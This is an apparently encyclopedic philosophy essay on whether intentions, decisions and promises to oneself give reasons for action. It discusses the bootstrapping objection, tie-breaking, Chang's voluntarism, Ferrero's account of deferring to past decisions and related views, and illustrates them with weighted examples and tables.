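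The small-improvement test starts with two options, *A* and *B*, neither better than the other, and a slightly improved version of *A*, called *A*+. If *A* and *B* are equally good, *A*+ must be better than *B*. So if *A*+ is not better than *B*, *A* and *B* are not equally good. Philosophers usually call such options incomparable or incommensurable. The test can mislead, because someone who merely doesn't know which of two careers is better would also be unmoved by an extra hundred pounds for one of them. It rules out equality only if the person choosing is right that neither career is better.

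### The tie-breaker view

Scanlon holds that intentions give reasons only as tie-breakers. If Anna could equally well phone her colleague or write to him, then on this view her decision to phone gives her a reason to phone. The traveller who mistakenly decides to go to Paris gains no such reason, because staying at home was already the better option.

The restriction to ties has to be strict. Suppose phoning and writing each have merits of 10, and Anna's intention to phone adds 0.5. If writing then improves to 10.2 and the intention still counts, phoning totals 10.5, so she ought to phone even though writing is better. The intention must therefore stop counting as soon as the tie ends. A chairman's casting vote has the same cutoff, since it counts only when the other votes are tied and even a majority of one rules it out. But a committee gives its chairman a casting vote because it needs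 some way to reach a result. Anna can reach a result just by picking up the phone, and it is not obvious that she also needs a reason to prefer phoning.

### Making reasons by willing

In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Ruth Chang defends the bolder view that a person can turn a consideration into a reason by an act of will. Suppose you take the sweet tones of the harp as a reason to play it. Chang thinks that, under suitable conditions, you thereby make them a reason for you to play. The reason is still the sound of the harp, but your willing explains why the sound has the force of a reason for you.

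Chang's main evidence comes from choices like the one between philosophy and the trapeze. In this case, the woman has pictured herself writing articles and swinging on a trapeze, has taken advice from people she respects, and is now practically certain that her reasons have "run out", meaning that they do not determine which career to choose. Going over them again would be as irrational as getting up to check a light she is practically certain she turned off. Yet it seems wrong for her to pick a career the way she might pick a can of soup. It seems appropriate for her to keep deliberating, and she may end up with most reason to choose one of the careers.

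Chang's explanation is that a person can create new reasons when her existing ones don't settle the choice. If she takes the pleasure of argument as a reason to become a philosopher, she may then have most reason to become one, while someone else with the same options makes herself a trapeze artist. Chang thinks people also make themselves into individuals with different reasons this way, so that one has most reason to spend her weekends at wild parties and another to stay home and read.

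A common objection to views of this kind is that a Mafioso could give himself a reason to kill his enemies by willing their deaths. On Chang's view he cannot, because willing creates reasons only where the reasons that do not depend on the will do not settle the choice, and the reasons against murder do settle it. Chang also limits this power to options that are "on a par", which Pettit, in *On Three Dogmas of Normativity*, glosses as being in roughly the same neighbourhood of value without being equal. This requirement makes the created reasons more durable. An extra hundred pounds a year would break an exact tie between two careers, leaving no room for willing, but it would not decide between two careers that are on a par.

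The career case has other possible explanations. The woman may be finding out which life appeals to her, and Kay, in *When Reasons Run Out*, describes a family of theories, called subjectivism, on which favouring an option is itself a source of reasons. She would then need no special act of will. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, raises a different problem, arguing that Chang's account cannot, by itself, reconcile the normative significance of commitments with their being acts of will. If the woman can stop willing whenever she likes, it is hard to see how the reason binds her. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, grants that a power to create reasons seems mysterious, and argues that appeals to social practices, principles, interests or values do not adequately explain it.

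Even if Chang is right, intending is not enough to create a reason. Someone could choose philosophy by tossing a coin and fully intend to pursue it without taking anything about philosophy as a reason in Chang's sense.

### Tasmania or Melbourne

Cullity agrees that decisions make a difference when no option is best, but describes the difference differently. In his example, he can go on holiday to Tasmania or Melbourne, and neither is better. He decides on Tasmania. The next day a friend offers him spare tourist maps of both places. He now seems to have a reason to take the map of Tasmania and none to take the map of Melbourne, although the merits of the two places have not changed.

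His explanation begins with two facts about his situation before he decides:

1. He has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne and sufficient reason to go to Tasmania.
2. He has decisive reason not to go to both.

Once he has decided on Tasmania, and assuming he will go there unless he changes his mind, going to Melbourne would mean going to both. He still lacks sufficient reason to go to both, so he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, and therefore no longer has sufficient reason to take a map of it. Cullity calls the decision a second-order reason because it explains why the attractions of Melbourne no longer suffice, but does not itself count in favour of going to Tasmania.

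Without a restriction, this argument proves too much. The concertgoer has decided to go to Sunday's concert, and she has decisive reason not to combine it with preparing for Monday's meeting, since she would prepare badly. The same steps would imply that she no longer has sufficient reason to prepare, which is absurd because she ought to prepare. Cullity may hold his decision about Tasmania fixed while working out what else to do because that decision was permissible, but the concertgoer may not do the same with hers.

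He is also free to reconsider the decision. If he wakes up preferring Melbourne and has booked nothing, he can go there instead. He no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne as well as Tasmania. On this reading, the decision explains which map he should take while he has the plan, but it gives him no reason to keep the plan.

### Abraham on the road

Changing one's mind can do harm when the options are incomparable. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, discusses the biblical story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither choice is better and the two are not equal. Abraham decides to obey and sets out for the mountain, but on the way he changes his mind and takes Isaac home. Suppose too that the journey does some harm, perhaps because Isaac no longer trusts his father.

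We can give each value its own score, on the understanding that nobody can add the two scores together:

| What Abraham does | Obedience to God | Isaac's good |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 10 |
| Sets out and sacrifices Isaac | 10 | 0 |
| Sets out and turns back | 0 | 8 |

In this example, one course is better than another only if it scores higher on one value and no lower on the other. Each pair of scores gives obedience first and Isaac's good second. At home, Abraham compares staying (0, 10) with the sacrifice (10, 0). Neither is better, so he may set out. On the road, he compares the sacrifice with turning back (0, 8). Again neither is better, so he may turn back. But this outcome is worse than if he had stayed home, since Isaac has lost 2 and Abraham has gained nothing in obedience. If he keeps setting out and turning back, and each abandoned journey costs Isaac another 2, Isaac's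 good is down to 2 after four journeys, even though Abraham never chose an option that was worse than the alternative he faced.

Exactly equal options do not create this trap. If the sacrifice and staying at home were each worth 10 on a single scale, and turning back were worth 8, Abraham would have decisive reason to go on once he had set out. The trap depends on the feature that the small-improvement test detects, which is that a small change in value, such as the loss from turning back, does not make either remaining option better than the other.

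Ferrero (2010) reports in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* that Broome requires a person to carry out an intention unless he repudiates it. To repudiate an intention rather than merely lose it, a person "must at least think about it for a moment". Broome does not conclude that Abraham's intention gives him a reason to go on. He says that Abraham has no reason not to repudiate the intention, since he had no reason to form that particular one. Abraham would violate the requirement if he simply wandered home. He would satisfy it if he deliberately turned back on all four journeys, though Isaac would be no better off than if Abraham had wandered home each time.

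A stricter rule might forbid setting out and then turning back. This is good advice while Abraham is at home, but once he has set out, he could obey it only by killing Isaac. It is more plausible that the rule lapses when he leaves, because the better option that supported it, staying at home, is no longer open to him.

### Brunero's objection

On the tie-breaker view, Abraham's decision to obey would give him more reason to go on than to turn back, so he would not waste the journey. But the decision would also make it true that he ought to kill his son. If he had decided the other way that morning, it would have been true that he ought not to. Many people will doubt that Abraham's options are incomparable, but the career case has the same structure. Deciding to join the circus would make it a mistake to become a philosopher, though becoming one would have been a good choice an hour earlier.

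*Are intentions reasons?* (Brunero 2007) argues that an objection to treating intentions as reasons also applies to the tie-breaker view. One way to develop this thought is that, in a tie, a decision cannot make a wrong option right, but it can still make a permissible option wrong, although nothing has changed except the person's mind. Broome's original example was already a tie, since it involved someone with no reasons either way who happens to decide on something and so ought to do it.

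A defender could say that the person remains free to drop the intention, and that the reason will disappear with it. That makes the result milder, but a reason that lasts only until one changes one's mind cannot count against changing it.

Brunero suspects that people accept the tie-breaker view because they confuse it with a very similar but harmless claim. That claim is probably his own proposal that an intention matters as evidence that a step will help to achieve the end. On this proposal, Anna's reason to charge her phone would still come from the merits of phoning.

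### Whether an arbitrary choice binds later

In *On the Normativity of Intentions*, Verbeek argues from an example that even an arbitrary choice gives you a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to stay settled. He imagines picking one of two equally good options under time pressure, then learning something that makes him doubt that they are equal. He checks and finds that they are. He thinks he should carry on with the one he picked, without deciding again, and that he would be fickle if he did not.

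Ferrero denies this. He calls an arbitrary choice between equally good options a selection, and asks why anyone should be bound by one later. Dropping a selection is not like rejecting one's earlier view of the merits, because the merits never favoured the selected option. In his example, he is driving to a party and can take either of two equally good routes. He has offered a friend a lift, and the friend does not mind which route he takes but needs to know where to wait. This looks like a case in which Ferrero must choose in advance and then keep to his choice.

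Ferrero argues that the choice itself never affects what the traveller should do. Until the traveller rings the friend or reaches the junction where the routes divide, he can forget his choice or change it repeatedly without being irrational or endangering the plan. After that, he should keep to a route because the friend is waiting on a particular corner or because it is too late to turn round. If he had privately settled on route A but told the friend to wait on route B, he should take B. Ferrero concludes from Buridan's ass that people must be able to pick an option and act on it at once, but need not stick to what they picked earlier.

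He allows that a selection may leave a person with a habit or inclination to act on it, which she may be glad to have. Someone without such inclinations could make herself predictable in other ways, for example by making promises or side bets. Ferrero also objects that not all decisions are between equal options, so theories that start from selections leave the authority of other decisions unexplained.

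In the party case the routes are equal, so once Ferrero is on route A, the petrol he would waste by turning back is enough to make A better. But the trapeze and philosophy are incomparable careers, and a year at circus school need not make the trapeze the better one. Someone who chooses afresh between them every year may therefore never go far enough in either to settle the question, and may end up with neither. She has good reason to want a habit of sticking to such choices. But, as with Bratman's pragmatic defence of coherence, the value of the habit does not show that she has a reason to stick to this particular choice.

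Sarah Paul argues that breaking decisions also erodes a person's trust in them. If Anna often decides to phone and then writes instead, she may stop expecting to act on her decisions, and they will be less useful to her in planning. This could give her a reason to keep even an arbitrary decision, though the strength of that reason depends on the details. One change of mind about a phone call will hardly damage her confidence, and one that she forgets by the evening will not damage it at all. The bootstrapping objection does not rule out this kind of reason, since it comes from an effect of breaking the decision.

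### Heads for Alice, tails for Bill

Verbeek's best case for the authority of arbitrary choices is a lottery. A mother has one treat and two children, Alice and Bill, who are equally deserving and equally keen. Tossing a coin would be fairer than just handing the treat to one of them. She could let heads stand for Alice and tails for Bill, or the other way round, and nothing favours either assignment. She decides on heads for Alice, and the coin comes up heads.

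The children are as deserving as before, but the mother now has a reason to give the treat to Alice. Bill cannot complain that his claim is as good as Alice's, or demand another toss, because he has had his chance. If the mother had made the opposite assignment, the same toss would have given her a reason to give the treat to Bill. Verbeek concludes that the mother's decision created a new reason, which does not depend on any merit in the assignment she chose.

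He is right that the decision matters, but it matters because the mother already had a reason to treat her children fairly. Before the toss, she could have swapped the assignment as often as she liked, but if she swapped it afterwards, she would know who was going to win and would in effect be choosing between the children herself. If she had tossed the coin to choose between two identical mugs, she could ignore the result, because she has no duty to treat mugs fairly.

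Cullity reaches a similar conclusion about groups. When people disagree about what to do together, fairness can require them to follow a fair procedure and respect its outcome, even if the outcome is a mistake. Their decision is then a reason to do what they decided, though a complete account of this reason must also mention fairness. Cullity takes the bootstrapping objection to show that a decision can be a reason to act on it only if there is some further reason to do so. The mother's lottery meets this condition, but the choice between Tasmania and Melbourne does not, since one person makes it with nothing booked and nobody waiting.

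### Whether ties are an exception

Some versions of the bootstrapping objection do not apply to ties. Piller attributes the bootstrapping problem to irrational intentions, and picking one of two equal piles of hay is not irrational. Ferrero rejects selections as a source of lasting authority, but he also thinks the reasons they are supposed to create would not involve bootstrapping, because a selection only breaks a tie and the person can always revoke it. So a defender of tie-breaking reasons can fairly say that the Paris case does not refute their view.

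A small incentive to change plans is a better test of the tie-breaker view. Suppose that holidays in Tasmania and Melbourne are incomparable, and that you decided on Tasmania yesterday but have booked nothing. Today a hotel in Melbourne offers you a free night, which makes Melbourne slightly more attractive but leaves the two holidays incomparable. If you had not yet decided, you could reasonably have chosen either. On the tie-breaker view, you now ought to turn the offer down, because the tie remains and your intention breaks it in favour of Tasmania. Yet it is hard to believe that taking the free night and going to Melbourne would be a mistake.

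The verdict that you should take the map of Tasmania while you still plan to go there gives the tie-breaker view no advantage, since Cullity and Brunero can both explain it. The cases in which a tie-breaking decision does bind you don't help the view either, because they also involve another person, such as a friend on a street corner or a child who has already lost the toss. Tie-breaking is therefore not a true exception to the objection. Chang's view could still supply an exception, but only for people who have done more than make a decision.

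## Promises to oneself and reliance on plans

A promise can give you a reason to act, though a private decision between two holidays apparently cannot. If you have promised to meet a friend in Tasmania, a free night in Melbourne doesn't justify going there instead, even though all you did was say a few words. Piller uses promises to challenge the bootstrapping objection. He replaces "intending" with "promising" in Richard Holton's statement of the objection. The conclusion is then that promises give no reasons, which hardly anyone believes.

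The arithmetic of the Paris case also applies to promises. If the reasons for going fall short by 1 and a promise to a friend weighs 2, you ought to go once you have promised, even if you promised only because you had miscalculated. Few people would find this absurd, so it cannot always be wrong to say that someone's own act has reversed what she ought to do. Piller thinks the step from promises to intentions is small, given his distinction between reasons and the rules behind them.

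### Claims and reliance

Whether the step is small depends on why promises give us reasons. A promise gives someone else a claim on you. Your friend can complain if you fail to turn up, and she can let you off, but you cannot let yourself off. If you discover you were wrong about Paris, you still have to ask her to let you off. The traveller who has only decided to go can drop the plan without asking anybody.

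Promises also tend to invite reliance, since your friend may book a room because of what you said, but reliance cannot be the whole explanation. In Daniel Kading's example, A promises B to do something after B's death. A still seems to have an obligation once B has died, even though B no longer has any plans for A to upset. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories of promising appeal to a convention or to the expectations that promisers create, while others hold that promisers obligate themselves directly, by their own powers. Seana Shiffrin instead appeals to the relationship between the promiser and the person she promises.

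Piller's analogy works best if promisers bind themselves directly. Even then, someone who promises a friend something gives her a claim, while someone who privately decides on Paris gives nobody a claim. The analogy would be much closer if people could make binding promises to themselves, because such a promise, like a private decision, would involve no second person.

### The release paradox

Suppose a woman says to herself on New Year's Day, "I promise to cut down on screen time this year." Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that nobody can owe a duty to herself. Applied to her promise, his argument runs like this:

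1. The person who receives a promise can release the promiser from it.
2. Someone who makes a promise to herself is both the promiser and the person who receives it.
3. So she can release herself whenever she likes.
4. An obligation from which a person can release herself whenever she likes does not bind her.
5. So a promise to oneself does not bind.

Thomas Hobbes had reasoned the same way about a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him: "he is free, that can be free when he will."

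Singer accepts the conclusion. He thinks that people who say they promise themselves something are only expressing a "settled determination" to do it. If so, the New Year's promise is an emphatic intention and cannot help show that intentions give reasons. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, cites two philosophers who agree with Singer about promises, Margaret Paton and Alison Hills. They defend duties to oneself that nobody can waive, but deny that we can make binding promises to ourselves.

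Owing something to oneself may be more ordinary than Singer allows. In *Promises to the Self*, Habib (2009) points out that an army paymaster owes herself her pay just as she owes another soldier his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes another of his examples, in which a sales manager promises $100 to next week's top seller and includes herself in the contest. These cases show that one person can be both debtor and creditor, but not that a private promise binds, since the paymaster acts for the army and the manager's whole team heard her promise.

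The more direct reply is to reject the fourth premise. Your friend could let you off the trip to Paris at any moment, but you are bound until she does. Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, argues that the possibility of release does not rule out promises to oneself either. A person who can release herself is still bound until she does.

Muñoz supports this reply with some logic. Let *P* mean "it is permissible that". Hobbes's saying then becomes the principle that whatever you may make permissible is permissible already:

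*PP*(*a*) → *P*(*a*)

Being able to get permission to do something doesn't mean you already have it. You may ask Carol for permission to ride her bike, and if she gives it, you may ride. It doesn't follow that you may take the bike without asking. Similarly, people who can release themselves from an obligation are still bound until they do so. A student who can drop a class at any time still has to attend until she signs the form. Molina (2023) argues in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* that a person can even have an obligation to somebody else while keeping the power to release herself from it.

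### Obligations without reasons

Suppose you have promised to drive a friend home from the airport, and you know he would happily let you off if you rang. Muñoz's defence leads him to think that you owe your friend the lift, but that this gives you no reason to drive, only a reason not to abandon your friend without ringing first. His principle is that a consideration that would lose its force if you did something cannot be a reason against doing it, because it could never persuade you not to. A promise to yourself is in a worse position, because if deciding to spend the evening on your phone is enough to release you from your promise to use it less, the promise cannot count against that decision.

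So Muñoz can keep duties to oneself, but his account of them doesn't help someone who thinks intentions give reasons. His principle raises the same problem for intentions if they give reasons only while one has them.

Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, replies that failing to drive does not by itself end your duty to the friend. The duty ends if he releases you, but if you simply stay at home, you have broken your promise. The same reply can be made for some intentions. The lazy concertgoer never dropped her plan, so any reason it gave her would have survived her failure to buy a ticket. But Schaab's reply leaves open how the promise or the intention could stop someone who is about to release herself from it.

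Schaab also doubts that a duty could fail to give reasons. In one of Schaab's examples, a painter called Francis has just finished his masterpiece when his older brother ridicules it. Francis destroys the painting to win his brother's approval, and afterwards blames himself, which seems appropriate. But if destroying the painting released him from any duty to himself to preserve it, and the duty had never given him a reason, it is hard to see what he could blame himself for.

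### Limiting the power of release

Rosati says any real difficulty with promises to oneself lies in distinguishing release from breach. If the woman with the New Year's promise picks up her phone out of boredom, she has either broken her promise or released herself from it, and her behaviour might look the same in both cases.

Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, offers a way to tell them apart. She holds that release works only if it is autonomous, which requires the person to endorse it on reflection. In her example, a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, while a leading scientist does so after deciding that the possible breakthrough is worth the risk to her health. Only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. By this standard, the woman breaks her promise if she picks up the phone out of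 boredom, but she can release herself if she concludes, after some thought, that she is losing friends by cutting down.

Schaab limits release differently, by dividing a person according to their roles. A philosopher who also loves video games may owe it to himself, as a philosopher, to finish a paper. He can waive this duty only from his perspective as a philosopher, and from that perspective the mere wish to play a game is not a reason to waive it.

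Paul Schofield distinguishes between a person's perspectives at different times. He thinks a smoker may owe it to herself, as the person who will later be ill, not to smoke now. She cannot waive the duty now because she does not yet occupy that later perspective. Muñoz objects that this would make it wrong to have your wisdom teeth out, since you cannot now release yourself from a duty not to cause yourself pain next week. Schofield can answer that our duties to our future selves are less strict than the objection assumes. Schaab replies that Schofield would then have to explain why they are so much weaker than our duties to other people, when his view depends on treating the two as alike.

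Dividing a person into selves at different times works especially badly for promises. Suppose that on Monday you promise yourself to go running on Friday. If you made the promise to your Monday self, no one is left to release you on Friday, so you are more tightly bound than you would be to a living friend. If you made it to your Friday self, you can release yourself just when the promise is supposed to make you run. But a promise to oneself may not require two selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* remarks that a person can pinch herself without being two people.

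Kanygina's account avoids these problems, but it gives a self-promise little power over a careful person. Suppose the traveller who miscalculated had promised herself to go to Paris. Once she finds the mistake, she can think the matter through and release herself, as she should. Her promise would stop her only from changing her mind carelessly or out of weakness of will. If release were harder than that, she might have to take the worse trip because of something she once said to herself. This is no easier to believe than Broome's original case.

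### Promises and firm intentions

Rosati thinks promises to oneself matter because they serve our interest in having effective authority over ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as a way of staking one's self-respect on a decision. A smoker who planned to stop and then lights a cigarette has failed to carry out her plan. If she had promised herself to stop, she may also feel that she can no longer take her own word seriously.

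In *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others*, Dannenberg (2015) borrows Nietzsche's idea of a "memory of the will". On this view, you promise yourself something to preserve and protect what you value, and you can want to do this without distrusting yourself. He also argues that you cannot sincerely promise something to another person without promising it to yourself. If he is right, self-promises are part of ordinary promising, and it would be odd to dismiss them as figures of speech. But a promise to yourself might still not bind you when nobody else is involved.

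A loss of self-respect is an effect of breaking the promise, so a reason to avoid that loss is no exception to the bootstrapping objection. Someone who took her resolutions equally seriously could lose as much self-respect by breaking one. Kyle Fruh suggests that dissolving a promise to oneself too easily can reveal a lack of "moral fiber". That may be so, but it is a criticism of the promisor's character, like the criticism of the fickle Anna, and does not show that she had a reason to do what she promised.

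Insincere promises are a better test of what a promise adds to an intention. Hinchman (2010) observes in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* that people can make insincere commitments to others, but that it is not obvious how anyone could make one to herself. If you promise to meet a friend in Paris without intending to go, she can still hold you to it. If you say the same words to yourself without intending to go, it is hard to see what you have committed yourself to. This suggests that the commitment comes mostly from the intention, which is roughly what Singer thought.

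Defenders of self-promises could reply that a drinker who pledges to stay sober has done more than plan to, because he now regards himself as answerable for keeping his word. That may be true, but most intentions, like Anna's decision to phone her colleague, involve no such pledge. Even a successful defence of self-promises would therefore leave ordinary intentions without any reason-giving force of their own.

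### Costs that follow a decision

A decision can still change a person's reasons by changing her circumstances. Cullity imagines standing in a supermarket queue when he realises the toothpaste in his basket costs 5 cents more than a better brand. He had decisive reason to choose the other tube, but it may no longer be worth losing his place to fetch it. If so, he now has most reason to buy the one he wrongly chose. Cullity says his decision explains why he is in the queue, but his reason to stay is the trouble of going back.

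One way to check this is to imagine the same effects without the decision. If Cullity had picked up the wrong tube by accident and noticed only in the queue, he would have had the same reason not to go back. The same is true of other people's expectations. If Anna's colleague is staying in to wait for her call, she has as much reason to phone even if she lied when she told him she had decided to.

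Money is more confusing, because people often feel that having spent it is itself a reason to continue. Suppose a weekend in Paris is worth 120 to you before you subtract the fare of 30, and a weekend at home is worth 100. You mistakenly decide to go to Paris, and you buy a ticket.

| Situation | Going | Staying | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you buy the ticket | 120 − 30 = 90 | 100 | staying |
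| After you buy a refundable ticket | 120 − 30 = 90 | 100 | staying |
| After you buy a nonrefundable ticket | 120 − 30 = 90 | 100 − 30 = 70 | going |
| The same, but a party makes home worth 130 | 120 − 30 = 90 | 130 − 30 = 100 | staying |

Buying the nonrefundable ticket makes going the better option because going then costs you nothing more. The 30 you have spent comes off both totals, so it favours neither option. This is why you should stay for the party in the last case, even though the ticket will go to waste. With the refundable ticket, you can get the 30 back by staying, so the comparison is the same as before you bought it. If a child playing with your laptop had bought the nonrefundable ticket by mistake, you would have just as much reason to use it.

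These effects can build on each other, which philosophers sometimes call snowballing. Once you have the ticket, it makes sense to book a hotel, and once you have paid for the hotel, the remaining cost of going is even lower. A poor decision can therefore turn into a plan you ought to carry out. But at each stage, whether you ought to continue depends on what you would gain and lose from then on, and your intention adds nothing to either side.

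Past effort sometimes seems to matter for a different reason. Raz's marathon runner, who has run a marathon on each of the first nineteen days of the month, may have more reason to run on the 20th than a newcomer does, because only he can still complete a marathon every day of the month. If an injury on the 21st were certain to stop him, the nineteen marathons would no longer give him this reason.

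### Deciding together

A group's decision can give its members a reason without any of these effects, because fairness can require them to respect the outcome of a fair procedure. Cullity has in mind choices that will affect many members in important ways and that the group has time to deliberate about together.

Suppose a village needs a footbridge. The case for the northern site weighs 10 and the case for the southern site weighs 9, but after a fair debate, the villagers vote for the southern one. If respecting the vote weighs 3, the southern site now has 12 in its favour, and they ought to build there. Their decision has reversed what they ought to do, even though it was a mistake and nobody has yet bought any timber.

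The arithmetic is the same as in the Paris case, but the result is much easier to accept. The villagers who preferred the northern site have to respect the vote because their neighbours had as much right to a say as they did. Their neighbours had that right before anybody voted, so the vote is only part of the reason. Fairness would give the villagers no reason to respect a rigged vote, and if the southern bank were about to collapse, that danger would outweigh any reason fairness gave.

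Fairness allows the villagers to change their minds together. If they all learn that they misread the survey, they can hold another vote. But it would be unfair for a few of them to move the stakes to the northern site overnight because they are sure the others were wrong. The lone traveller overrides no one else when she drops her trip to Paris. Even if we treated her as a committee of the self who decided on Monday and the self who must pack on Friday, the decision would not have been fair, because only the Monday self would have had a vote.

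## Deferring to an earlier decision

The lone traveller may drop her plan to go to Paris whenever she likes, and dropping it satisfies the wide-scope requirement just as well as booking a seat. Yet plans usually persist. She packs on Friday because she decided on Monday to go, without reconsidering whether Paris is worth it. If she is always allowed to drop the intention, it is hard to see why it should persist by default.

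### Why intentions persist

Broome builds this default into his requirement that people carry out an intention unless they deliberately repudiate it. He explains the default by noting that people usually keep an intention until they carry it out, and that without this psychological tendency nobody could finish anything that takes time. He adds that this causal process is rational because it is "normatively sanctioned".

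Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, objects that Broome's account makes a decision work like a lit fuse, an image he takes from David Velleman. Someone who has lit a fuse need do nothing more for the bomb to go off. On Ferrero's reading of Broome, the traveller exercises her judgement on Monday and need not exercise it again unless she wants to stop the process. Packing on Friday would then not be an exercise of judgement, though we may be glad that people tend to carry out their decisions.

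Ferrero also considers a second reading of Broome, on which the traveller packs to avoid being inconsistent. He grants that it may be inconsistent to decide to do something right now and not do it. But he sees no basic inconsistency in deciding on Monday and not going on Friday, because people can reasonably change their minds in between. Saying that rationality requires her to go by default only restates what needed explaining. Also, she can satisfy the wide-scope requirement equally well by keeping the intention or dropping it, whereas the default favours keeping it.

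Verbeek, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, thinks that the pressure to persist with an intention is a reason, not a requirement. Requirements of coherence concern how several attitudes fit together, and they are strict, so a person either meets them or fails to, and nothing outweighs them. The pressure to persist concerns a single intention, and other considerations can outweigh it without making it disappear.

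A simpler explanation of this weight may be that reopening a question takes time and attention, and going over the same considerations again is less and less likely to improve the answer. Verbeek considers this reply on behalf of those who deny that intentions matter in themselves. He thinks they concede the point by giving it, since they now admit that the deliberation behind an intention provides a reason against reconsidering. But a reason to leave a question closed is not a reason to go to Paris. Once the traveller has reopened the question, the time it took no longer bears on whether she should go.

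The felt pull of an intention is even weaker evidence that the intention gives a reason to act. In *The Subjective Authority of Intention*, O'Brien explains the "hold" an intention has on a person by the inner structure of intending. When she adopts an intention, she comes to see herself as open to criticism. The man who plans to poison his uncle could feel this hold as strongly as anyone, and it would not give him a reason to continue.

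### Deliberating once

Ferrero wants to explain how a decision can make a difference later without manipulating the person who made it. Suppose the traveller bets a friend £100 that she will go to Paris. The bet may get her onto the train, but it has nothing to do with the merits of the trip, and it would still give her a reason to go if she came to think the trip pointless. Ferrero thinks ordinary decisions do not work like this.

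Like Bratman, he starts from the usefulness of deliberating in advance and relying on the result later. His theory has five steps:

1. A person deliberates and decides what to do at some later time.
2. When that time comes, she remembers what she decided.
3. Her past decision, as she remembers it, gives her a reason to act as she decided and a second reason to disregard everything else that bears on the choice.
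4. She normally accepts both by default, simply by not questioning them, and acts.
5. They are valid only while she is warranted in believing that fresh deliberation, in suitable conditions, would lead her to the same conclusion.

The second reason in step 3 is what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A juror has one when the judge tells her to disregard a remark. She is not supposed to weigh the remark against the rest of the evidence, however strongly it suggests guilt. Raz calls the combination of an ordinary reason and an exclusionary one a protected reason. In Ferrero's theory the protection is complete, so the decision is the person's only basis for acting.

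It would be too simple to ask whether she would agree with her decision if she deliberated now. She may be too nervous or distracted to think properly, and that is when she most needs to rely on her earlier thinking. Ferrero therefore sets four conditions:

- she was not irrational or weak-willed when she decided;
- her conditions for deliberating were good enough then and have not improved since;
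- she decided from the practical standpoint she has now, meaning her present concerns, values and preferences; and
- she can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion again if she deliberated in conditions as good as the earlier ones, free of any irrationality she now suffers from.

Under the third condition, a woman who planned at twenty to move to the city at forty need not defer to that plan if she no longer cares about city life, even if she made the plan carefully.

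### A walker at a fork

Suppose a walker spends an evening in a mountain hut with a good map, a weather forecast and an experienced warden to consult. She has to choose between the valley route and the ridge route to the next village. The reasons for the valley weigh 10 and the reasons for the ridge weigh 9, and she decides on the valley. At the fork next morning, she is cold, and the rain is too heavy for her to unfold the map. She remembers her decision but not all the details behind it.

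She is warranted in deferring. She was thinking clearly in the hut, she cannot do better now, she wants the same things from the walk, and she has no reason to expect that she would decide differently if she could sit down with the map again. She takes the valley path without comparing the routes.

Now suppose that a man coming up from the valley tells her that the bridge has collapsed, so she would have to wade the river. This counts 3 against the valley. She is better informed than she was in the hut, and she can no longer expect fresh deliberation to favour the valley. Her decision loses its authority, and she has to compare the routes again. The result differs from what it would be if her decision were an ordinary reason with a weight of 3:

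| Situation | Valley | Ridge | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hut | 10 | 9 | valley |
| Bridge down, decision counted as an ordinary reason | 7 + 3 = 10 | 9 | valley |
| Bridge down, on Ferrero's theory | 7 | 9 | ridge |

Not all news has this effect. Nothing changes if the man praises the view from the ridge, which she already knew about. Ferrero also points out that people often stop deliberating before they have considered everything. The walker might have gone to bed without waiting for a later forecast because she thought it was unlikely to be worth the lost sleep. If someone mentioned that forecast at the fork, this would not by itself undo her decision. New considerations defeat such a decision only if having them leaves her better placed overall than when she stopped deliberating.

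She can also check a report without reconsidering her route. If she questions the man and learns that he means a different bridge, she is still acting on her original decision when she walks on.

### Why deference does not bootstrap

The problem in the Paris case came from adding the weight of an intention to the merits of the trip, which nobody does on Ferrero's theory. While the traveller is entitled to defer to her earlier decision, she does not weigh the merits. Once she finds her mistake, she cannot expect fresh deliberation to agree with that decision, so she sets it aside, weighs only the merits and stays at home.

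An undiscovered mistake is harder to deal with. Suppose the traveller never finds her error and has good grounds for thinking she reasoned well. She seems warranted in deferring to her decision, so her miscalculation may seem to have given her a reason to go. Ferrero answers that a decision is "transparent", meaning that it stands in for the assessment behind it, and the traveller remains answerable for that assessment. She may be blameless in relying on her decision and still be wrong to go, much as Cullity might be blameless in taking a drug that he has no reason to take.

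This answer works, but it makes the decision look more like evidence about her reasons than a further reason to choose Paris. Broome thinks that intending to do something gives you no reason to do it. Someone who agrees with him could accept almost all of Ferrero's theory and object only to his calling the decision a reason.

Ferrero does see a danger of bootstrapping in practice. Someone who never questioned her past decisions would treat them as conclusive, whatever their merits. If a friend challenges the traveller, she should either defend the trip or show that she has good grounds for trusting her decision. Answering that she decided to go is not enough. She should also watch for obvious signs that something has gone wrong, though constant checking would take up the effort that deciding in advance was meant to save.

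People with perfect information and unlimited time would not need to defer, because they could plan by predicting that they would keep reaching the same conclusion. Deferring sometimes changes what ordinary people do, but only in ways they would endorse if they could think as well now as they did before. The theory also explains why Ferrero denies that an arbitrary choice between equal options binds a person later. She cannot expect to pick the same option if she chooses again, so she can defer only to her earlier finding that the options were equal.

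### Commands, trust and entitlement

Verbeek defends a stronger view, on which intentions have authority in the way that laws do. He distinguishes obeying a law from merely conforming to it. A person who pays a tax because she fears a fine, or because she thinks the tax is a good one, only conforms. She obeys if she pays because it is the law. Her reason is then content-independent, meaning that it comes from parliament's having passed the law and not from the law's merits. Parliament also has some discretion. If it may set a sales tax, it can choose among several rates, and citizens have a reason to pay whichever it chooses. Verbeek accepts that this is bootstrapping but thinks it harmless because genuine authority has limits. The poisoner's intention would presumably fall outside them.

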